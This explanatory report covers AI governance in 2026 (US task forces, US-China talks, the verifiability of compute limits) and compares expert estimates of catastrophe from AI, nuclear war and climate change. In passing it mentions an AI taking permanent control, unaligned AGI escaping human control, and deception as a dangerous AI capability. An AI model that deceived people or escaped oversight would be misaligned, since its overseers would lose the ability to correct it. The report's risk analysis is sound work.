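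The Department of Justice announced its own task force on 5 November. Its aims are to coordinate prosecutions, stop foreign states and criminals from misusing AI, and protect American leadership, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

On 3 December members of Clayton's Force met the companies that had signed the Accord, and the White House announced the first deadlines, none of which concerns the pace of development. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and should have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will also "aim to" have its board committee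 review compliance by 31 January, so a committee could finish its review before the standards exist.

Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, because competitors who jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel. Gan notes that American guidance on joint standards weighs their benefits against the harm to competition, and he argues that agreements about safety and the pace of research should be treated differently from agreements about prices. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and is a vice chair of Clayton's Force, has warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". A common rule on speed would therefore probably need a law, or at least clear government permission.

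### Talks between Washington and Beijing

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September while Trump was publicly rejecting limits. When Xi visited Washington that week, he urged Trump to accept safeguards, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). In China's narrower account of the meeting, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

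Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes a vaguer account from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

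Bessent added that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. This is the measure most likely to slow frontier development in either country, but it slows only China's, and the American government wants to stay ahead. The United States could offer to ease the restrictions if it wanted China to agree to a common rule.

Neither government has announced any limit on how capable an AI system may become or how fast anyone may build it. The talks have been most successful on promises that don't require either side to give up much.

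### How AI differs from missiles and emissions

Rogoff expects lasting safety to require international cooperation, "much as nuclear arms control became indispensable during the Cold War". Governments have also negotiated agreements on climate change. Whether they could do the same for AI depends on what inspectors can check, how many parties must agree, how much a party would gain by cheating and how quickly the technology changes.

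Arms-control treaties have often covered only what the parties could verify. New START limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large enough for satellites and inspectors to count. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, because they could detect such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge programme to make such weapons.

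Emissions are easier to check. Governments report how much fuel their countries burn, and outsiders can compare those reports with trade statistics and satellite measurements, which might miss a few hidden factories but would reveal a hidden coal industry.

Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles, but easier than limits on biological weapons. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so a government would struggle to conceal one. But outsiders can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and Gan's common rule limits how computing power is divided between those two uses. To check compliance, inspectors would need either access to the data centre's records or monitoring devices on its hardware, and a company might fear that they would steal its secrets.

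The main advantage of joint limits on AI over climate agreements is that they need fewer parties. The Paris Agreement has nearly 200 members, each with its own industries to protect. A law that slowed the leading American developers would need only one government, and a common rule that included China would need two, as New START did. But more governments would have to join over time, because a long pause would let developers in other countries catch up.

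Cheating on joint limits has usually gained a country fairly little. A state that secretly deployed 50 warheads above New START's limit of 1,550 would have had 3% more than allowed, and its rival could still have destroyed it. Breaking a climate pledge is tempting because the country saves money while most of the extra warming harms other people, but it doesn't let the country dominate anyone. The Paris Agreement deals with this temptation by requiring little of governments, which set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

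In AI, a developer that cheats might win the race outright, or might believe that it would. How long it must hide the violation depends on how close the race is. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and both countries stop, a Chinese laboratory that cheated would need more than seven months of secret work at its normal speed to overtake, which gives inspectors some time. Two American companies that are almost level might change places after a few weeks. An agreement between companies in the same country would therefore need faster inspections than one between the two countries. But the companies' own government can inspect them without notice and punish them, which neither superpower can do to the other.

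The speed of change is probably the main reason AI is harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons. Negotiators took about a year to agree on New START, which then stayed in force for fifteen years, and a limit on warheads meant much the same at the end as at the beginning. A limit on AI would become outdated much sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1972, when they froze the number of their missile launchers but not their warheads. Both then put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

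A cap on computing power could fail in the same way. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of capability every year. Three years after the cap took effect, developers could stay within it and still build models that would once have needed eight times the cap. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap or limit capability directly. Updating the limits every five years, as countries do with their Paris pledges, could be too slow, because the whole takeoff in Gan's model lasts 18 months at full speed.

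### How far a joint limit is within reach

These differences make a national rule much more achievable than an international one. The US government could inspect the leading American companies and fine those that broke the rule, and a law could remove the doubts about competition policy. The obstacle is that the administration doesn't want such a rule, but a serious accident or an election might change that sooner than inspecting a rival's data centres becomes physically easier. A national rule would also have limited effect, because China's lag leaves room for a delay of months, not years.

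An agreement with China to slow development would need inspection methods that both governments trusted. Engineers could develop those methods now, while neither government wants a treaty, and they would lose little if the treaty never came. The experiment gives some further reason to think inspection would help. Its players responded to what they saw their rivals do, so companies and governments may find it easier to hold back if they can see others doing the same.

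A smaller measure can reduce expected risk as much as an ambitious one if a campaign is more likely to bring it about. Suppose, for illustration, that a common rule covering both countries would cut the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and that a large campaign would raise the chance of getting the rule by 5 points. The campaign would then reduce the expected risk by 0.2 points. If compulsory incident reports would cut the risk by 0.5 points, and the same campaign would raise the chance of getting them by 40 points, the expected reduction would also be 0.2 points.

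Small measures can also make larger ones possible, but this took time in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and first limited their long-range missiles nine years later, in 1972. At that pace, a channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026 would lead to limits on AI in about 2035. That would be too late if AI surpasses human scientists within a few years.

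## How likely AI, nuclear and climate catastrophes are judged to be

How much a joint limit could achieve depends on how large the danger is, and estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. The numbers are also easy to misread because surveys define catastrophe very differently. In one survey, it means the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, while another also counts $100 billion of damage.

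### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are one philosopher's judgements, and he warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would hardly affect his ranking. If his figure for AI were three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe.

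Much of the gap comes from counting only existential catastrophes, which excludes a nuclear war that people recover from but includes an AI taking permanent control without killing anyone. Ord also allowed for the efforts people will probably make to reduce each danger.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them.

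The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, while the AI experts gave 12% and 3%. For nuclear war, the superforecasters gave 4% for a catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, and the nuclear experts gave 8% and 0.55%.

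The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their medians imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would kill everyone, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. Based on these forecasts, someone could prioritize nuclear war to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths, or AI if they care mainly about preventing extinction. The experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

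Ord's figures aren't directly comparable with these, because they cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not just extinction. Even so, the nuclear experts must have judged the risk from nuclear war to be higher than he did, since their 0.55% for extinction alone is more than five times his 0.1% for all existential catastrophes from nuclear war. The superforecasters' 0.074% is compatible with his figure.

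People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, so part of the disagreement may reflect how dangerous each person thinks the world is in general. If so, a person's ranking of the dangers may be more reliable than their percentages.

### Why months of argument changed so little

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people for being right, but the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, and nobody would be alive to reward after an extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster predicts what other skilled forecasters will say, and the organisers can reward those who come closest as soon as all the answers are in.

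If everyone is trying hard to find the truth, a forecaster's own careful estimate should be a good guide to what the others will say. The method works less well when people know they disagree. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% but expects a group of sceptics to say 0.5% should predict 0.5%, and would then be rewarded for understanding the sceptics rather than AI.

The participants who predicted other people's views best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This counts slightly in favour of the lower estimates, since there is some evidence that people who are good at this task are also accurate on short-range questions. But a well-informed minority could score badly just because it overestimated how many people shared its view.

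Few participants changed their minds, although they argued for four months and the organisers paid for persuasive reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence methodically. It would be less puzzling if they had looked for evidence that supported their existing beliefs, and felt freer to do so when no result could embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

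The same lack of feedback makes sceptics' forecasts hard to check, because a forecast of almost no risk would look right for decades even if it were much too low. Forecasters who disagreed strongly about extinction also gave similar answers to 45 questions about nearer-term developments, so few events could prove either side wrong in time to matter.

Some of the reasons were more ordinary. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant said he spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a teammate's reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects and wished the teams had held calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

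A smaller follow-up tried to fix some of this by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. They still finished far apart, so tedious discussions can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%.

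### What faster AI progress adds

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the same threshold for a catastrophe as the tournament.

The panel forecast the risk under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in each scenario.

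| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures suggest that the experts expect the danger from AI to peak in the next few decades. In the rapid world, the figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards. The nuclear experts' 8% in the 2022 tournament averages about 0.1% a year. Together, the two surveys imply that AI would be about twice as dangerous as nuclear war until 2050 in the rapid world and about equally dangerous after that. In the slow world, the annual risk from AI would never be more than half that from nuclear war.

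LEAP measures the effect of faster progress, not of competition, and AI could advance rapidly without competition or stall despite it. Slowing AI down also wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by the 8 percentage points that separate the two scenarios. If AI advanced rapidly, forecasters would also learn that powerful AI was easier to build than they had thought, and a slowdown wouldn't change that. The difference therefore can't be used to estimate competition's share of the risk, which remains unknown.

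*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …*, a November 2025 critique of an earlier LEAP report, argues that the report's slowest scenario already described something close to AGI by the end of 2030. If the panel read the scenario that way, its 2% estimate for the slow scenario describes a world in which AI changes considerably.

The institute also calculated the share of total catastrophic risk that each person attributed to AI. Among experts, the median share was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. Dividing the median AI risk of 10% by that total also gives two-thirds, but the two methods can give different results. If three people put the AI risk at 1%, 4% and 20%, and the total at 10%, 5% and 25%, their shares are 10%, 80% and 80%. The median share is then 80%,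 but dividing the median AI risk by the median total gives 40%.

The forecasters also seem to have differed in how they classified catastrophes with more than one cause. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who attributed a small share to AI treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right. Two experts might therefore agree on the likelihood of a nuclear war that began with a false warning from an AI, but disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

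LEAP also asked about political change, which is more directly relevant to lock-in than deaths are. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expects that number to stay about the same until 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three do. These are not estimates of lock-in, because a country can recover from authoritarian rule, but they suggest many experts take the worry about AI and dictatorship seriously.

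The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government temporarily banned two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released them.

### A much lower threshold

Some of the highest recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In late 2025, the researchers questioned 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

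The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. They gave the highest probabilities to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (21.5%), and to people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). They put power centralisation at 18% and competitive dynamics, the study's term for the AI race, at 16.6%. They also rated average severity from 1 to 5, and the race tied for the highest rating, at 3.49.

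These numbers are far higher than LEAP's, but they describe much smaller events. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. COVID-19 would count, as would Hurricane Katrina for its financial damage. LEAP's threshold for deaths is more than 800 times as high.

LEAP also asked about a "major harm event" close to this size, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one did occur, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. They also counted damage to things like democracy,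 which may explain part of the difference, but they still seem to have been more pessimistic.

The study's figures can't be added, because the risks overlap. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. Competitive dynamics overlaps with the other risks by definition. A race does most of its harm by leading companies to release unsafe systems, and an expert could also count the resulting disaster under dangerous capabilities. The 16.6% therefore measures neither competition's share of AI risk nor how likely the same disasters would be without a race.

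Saeri and colleagues also asked the panel what would happen if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Competitive dynamics was not among them, although none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The panel apparently thought these efforts would help quite a lot with the race, which is more optimistic than the results of the models in which voluntary promises break down.

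MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That may well be right for a measured failure rate, but Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also say that a small change in the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

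### Climate change and nuclear war

Most of these surveys leave out climate change. The 2022 tournament asked about temperatures and clean technology, but not separately about a catastrophe caused by climate change. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons and biological dangers add up to about 8%, and their median for all causes was 9%, which leaves roughly 1 percentage point for climate change and everything else. Medians don't have to add up, so this is only a rough indication that the superforecasters thought climate change was unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity within five years. The five-year limit also makes climate change less likely to count as a catastrophe, because the deaths it causes may be spread over many decades.

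RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote it after Congress passed a 2022 law requiring an assessment of such risks over the next thirty years. They put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at less than 1%, but consider such warming potentially catastrophic. This roughly agrees with the earlier calculation of a 5% chance of passing 3.7°C, which implies about a 2% chance of passing 4°C if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. Both figures are for warming alone, and the probability of a global catastrophe would also depend on how 4°C affected harvests and governments.

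Willis and colleagues found published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%. These estimates cover any nuclear war, including one with a few small weapons that might kill far fewer people than the tournament's threshold required. Willis and colleagues gave no figure for AI catastrophe. They called its likelihood "deeply uncertain" because it depends on human decisions, and they found little evidence or rigorous modelling to base an estimate on.

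RAND's most reliable probabilities are for supervolcanoes and asteroids, natural hazards that few people would rank first. Scientists can estimate how often both occur without relying on opinion. Geological records suggest that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years, which gives a chance of about 0.5% by 2100. Asteroids around three kilometres across, large enough to devastate the world, hit Earth about once every ten million years.

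In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on extinction risks, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) reports that Ord and MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. But scientists have not ruled out some extreme cases. In one model, a type of cloud that cools the Earth breaks up once carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, three times today's level, which adds another 8°C of warming. That much carbon dioxide would already cause about 6.6°C of warming on a central estimate, so the total could make most inhabited places too hot to live in. The modellers say large uncertainties remain. Under current policies, carbon dioxide would stay far below 1,300 parts per million this century.

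Ó hÉigeartaigh also considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, but thinks it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with anything else that went wrong. Both groups in the tournament likewise thought nuclear war far more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone. Of the three dangers, Ó hÉigeartaigh links AI most directly to extinction, though he reports that many leading researchers think such an outcome highly unlikely.

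### Which figures can be compared

In the table below, figures with the same letter describe the same kind of event over similar periods. Those marked "none" have no proper match. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Source | Event | By | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | – | A |
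| Tournament experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 12% | 8% | – | A |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | Same | 2100 | 2% | – | – | A |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | Same | 2100 | 10% | – | – | A |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | – | B |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | – | B |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | C |
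| Follow-up, worried experts | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | – | – | C |
| Follow-up, sceptics | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | – | – | C |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | – | – | None |
| RAND, 2024 | Any nuclear war, or warming above 4°C | Nuclear: 2100 | – | Negligible to over 80% | Under 1% | None |

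Only Ord gives figures for all three dangers using one definition. The claim that surveys rank AI above climate change therefore relies either on one person's estimates or on comparing a survey with some other source. The comparison between AI and nuclear war has a firmer basis because the same tournament asked about both, though the ranking depends on the group and the threshold.

The two LEAP figures belong with group A only under their assumptions about progress. A forecast without such an assumption would presumably lie between 2% and 10%. The Delphi panel's figures are averages, while the tournament and LEAP report medians, which alone can make a large difference. If five people estimate a risk at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 5% and 20%, the median is 0.4% and the average is 5.1%. If all five deserve equal trust, the average is better for calculating an expected loss, but one very worried person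 can determine most of it.

### Who gives the estimates

The experts in the tournament were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many concluded years ago that AI is one of the greatest dangers. Since half the experts dropped out, those who remained may also have been unusually interested in the question.

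Superforecasters have their own biases. They earned the title mainly by answering political and economic questions over periods of up to two years, when expecting little change is usually right. That habit would mislead them if AI changed the world abruptly.

The choice of experts seems to matter about as much as the year. The 2022 experts gave 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The LEAP experts gave 10% four years later, even when told to assume rapid progress. In the meantime, AI had advanced faster than most people expected, which might have made experts more worried. The most likely explanation for the lower figure is that the 2022 group included more people who were already worried.

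The sources are also less independent than they look. The tournament gave its participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk to read, four of which were exactly 5%. The Delphi study's authors include Ó hÉigeartaigh and The Anh Han, who worked on the race experiment. Many of the study's authors also sat on its panel. Some figures may be similar because the same people have been reading each other's work.

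### How the question changes the answer

The institute also asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction, wording the question in two ways. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. It fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered with odds, such as 1 in 1,000. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the odds and how much from the examples, but few respondents can have had a firm number in mind.

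Experts' answers would probably vary much less. One of the institute's employees argued that most experts had already thought about the question and that superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But the tournament didn't test them in the same way, and even a small part of that effect would matter. If asking for odds reduced the AI experts' answers by a factor of ten, their 3% for extinction would become 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' figure.

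Wording also affects AI researchers' answers. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that in a survey of 2,778 of them, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded. This difference is modest compared with the public's, but it determines whether a majority of the researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

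The Delphi study gives a range of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This margin of error shows how much the panel's average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. Even a narrow margin doesn't show how wrong the whole panel might be about the future.

### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI tests, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

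The superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, a small fraction of what either group had predicted. If forecasters make the same mistakes over longer periods, dangerous AI could arrive sooner, and warming could be harder to limit, than they expect.

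Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The experts' better forecasts on AI therefore don't establish that they are right about extinction. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, which would score well every year until a catastrophe occurred. They failed partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

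The group medians were considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, which is a good reason to prefer them to any one person's estimate, including Ord's. Combining forecasts doesn't help much, though, when the whole group errs in the same direction, as it did on AI progress.

Different expectations about progress may no longer explain much of the disagreement. In a later LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts and superforecasters usually forecast similar progress, though experts predicted more progress when the two groups differed. The tournament also suggests that other factors matter. In a separate set of questions, its superforecasters gave a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. This rose to 1% if they assumed that AGI or something similarly powerful would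 arrive by 2070, which is still a third of the AI experts' 3%.

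## How risks as different as these are ranked

People who agree on every probability could still rank AI, nuclear war and climate change differently, because one might count years of healthy life, another money, and a third only whether humanity survives. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) calculates the risk from a threat as its expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by its expected severity. Most ranking methods start from expected loss but differ in what they count as a loss, whose losses they count, and whether they include the cost of prevention.

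### Counting years of healthy life

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health put very different dangers on a single scale. The medical journal The Lancet had announced the Commission in 2022, and its 35 members included specialists in health, economics, security and technology. They measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, so dying 40 healthy years early counts as 40 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as 2.

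The Commission considered hundreds of threats and kept 17. According to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026), each either would cause the loss of more than a billion disability-adjusted life years by 2100 in its reference scenario or could cause human extinction. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) puts the loss from COVID-19 at about 500 million. Only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI met the extinction criterion.

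A threat also had to be one that governments could do something about. For each threat, the Commission compared plausible best and worst futures between 2025 and 2100. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the difference "amenable" DALYs, the health loss that policy could still prevent. A threat that nobody could reduce would therefore score zero, however severe it was.

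By this measure, obesity comes to 23.1 billion DALYs, poor education to 16.1 billion, income inequality to 13.8 billion, malicious AI to 10.4 billion, nuclear conflict to 9.35 billion and climate change to 1.89 billion. These figures appear in Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

The category of malicious AI is broader than its name suggests. It includes AI-designed pathogens and attacks on hospitals and banks, but also "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", according to the Commission's report, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The figure doesn't show how much of this danger comes from competition between developers.

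Some of the Commission's exclusions are debatable. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the Commission also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. Nobody has built an artificial general intelligence that escapes human control either, so that part of the reasoning would apply to it too.

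### Why the Commission says this is not a ranking

CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the Commission and an editorial in The Lancet both warn against treating the Commission's figures as a ranking. News reports ranked them anyway. The warning is justified, partly because the figures rest on very different kinds of evidence. The Commission could use decades of health data to estimate the harm from obesity. For AI and nuclear war, it used qualitative assessments and expert judgement, according to El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear*.

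The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington supplied the Commission's forecasting methods for the better-documented threats. Its 2024 paper *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* acknowledges that the institute's models of wars and natural disasters need improvement. For pandemics, researchers can at least extrapolate from past outbreaks. The paper cites an estimate that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 has a 2 to 3% chance of occurring each year.

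The figures for AI and nuclear war also account for the probability of those events, while the climate figure is the difference in health loss between 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C, so the world will probably avoid much of the harm of 4.4°C anyway. If health loss rose in proportion to warming, limiting warming to 1.8°C instead of 2.8°C would save only about 0.7 billion DALYs. The saving would be smaller if each extra degree did more damage than the one before. But the Commission's estimate leaves out much of the harm from drought, failed harvests and displacement, and all harm after 2100, so the true figure could easily be larger than 1.89 billion.

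The 17 figures also can't be added together. The Commission calculated each separately, so if someone is both poor and obese, the same lost years of health may be counted in two of them. Its baseline forecast for all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100 is 246 billion DALYs.

### How much depends on the choice of forecasters

Anderson traces the Commission's AI probabilities to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.4% and AI experts put it at 3%. A rough calculation, not the Commission's own, shows that AI's rank depends on which estimate is used. If 8.2 billion people each lost 40 healthy years, extinction would amount to about 330 billion DALYs, more than all the disease and injury in the baseline forecast. Multiplying by the two probabilities gives 1.3 billion and 9.9 billion DALYs. The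 higher figure is close to the Commission's 10.4 billion, while the lower one would put AI behind climate change.

The match with the AI experts may be a coincidence. If the Commission's best case used 0.4% and its worst case 3%, the difference would be 2.6 percentage points, or 8.6 billion DALYs. The Commission may also count more than 40 years per death. It estimates that nuclear conflict would cause 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths, or about 70 DALYs per death, though some of those DALYs may come from illness among survivors. At 70 DALYs per person, extinction would amount to 574 billion DALYs, and a probability of 1.8% would be enough to produce the AI figure.

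A similar calculation can check the nuclear figure. In Xia and colleagues' American-Russian scenario, war starves 5.3 billion people, so preventing a 2.5% chance of it would save about 133 million lives on average. The Commission also counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams. These counts show how often such incidents happen, but since none led to nuclear war, we can't tell from them how often one would.

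Extinction is only part of the expected loss, since most nuclear catastrophes and many AI catastrophes would leave survivors. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed 30% of humanity, the ranking would depend on which forecasters one trusts. The superforecasters' probabilities would give an expected loss of 3.0 billion DALYs from AI and 4.1 billion from nuclear war, while the specialists' would give 18.8 billion from AI and 9.2 billion from nuclear war.

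The ranking also depends on the assumed death toll. If the smaller catastrophes killed only 10% of people, the minimum in the tournament's definition, the superforecasters' figures would be 1.8 billion for AI and 1.5 billion for nuclear war. On their forecasts, nuclear war causes the larger expected loss only if the smaller catastrophes kill more than about 14% of humanity on average. These figures are total expected losses, whereas the Commission counts only the part that policy could prevent.

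### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The Commission's figures say nothing about the price of prevention. Saving 23 billion DALYs from obesity might cost trillions of dollars, and a cheaper programme against a smaller danger could do more good with the same money. Effective altruists, including 80,000 Hours, often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. One version of the method defines these factors so that they multiply to the good done by an extra dollar:

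(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

The three factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose a problem will cause 10 billion DALYs, so that solving 1% of it would avert 100 million. Suppose also that the world spends $1 billion on the problem, and that spending 10% more would solve 1% of it. An extra $100 million would then avert 100 million DALYs, or one per dollar. If the world already spent $10 billion, the same 10% increase would cost $1 billion, and each dollar would avert only a tenth of a DALY.

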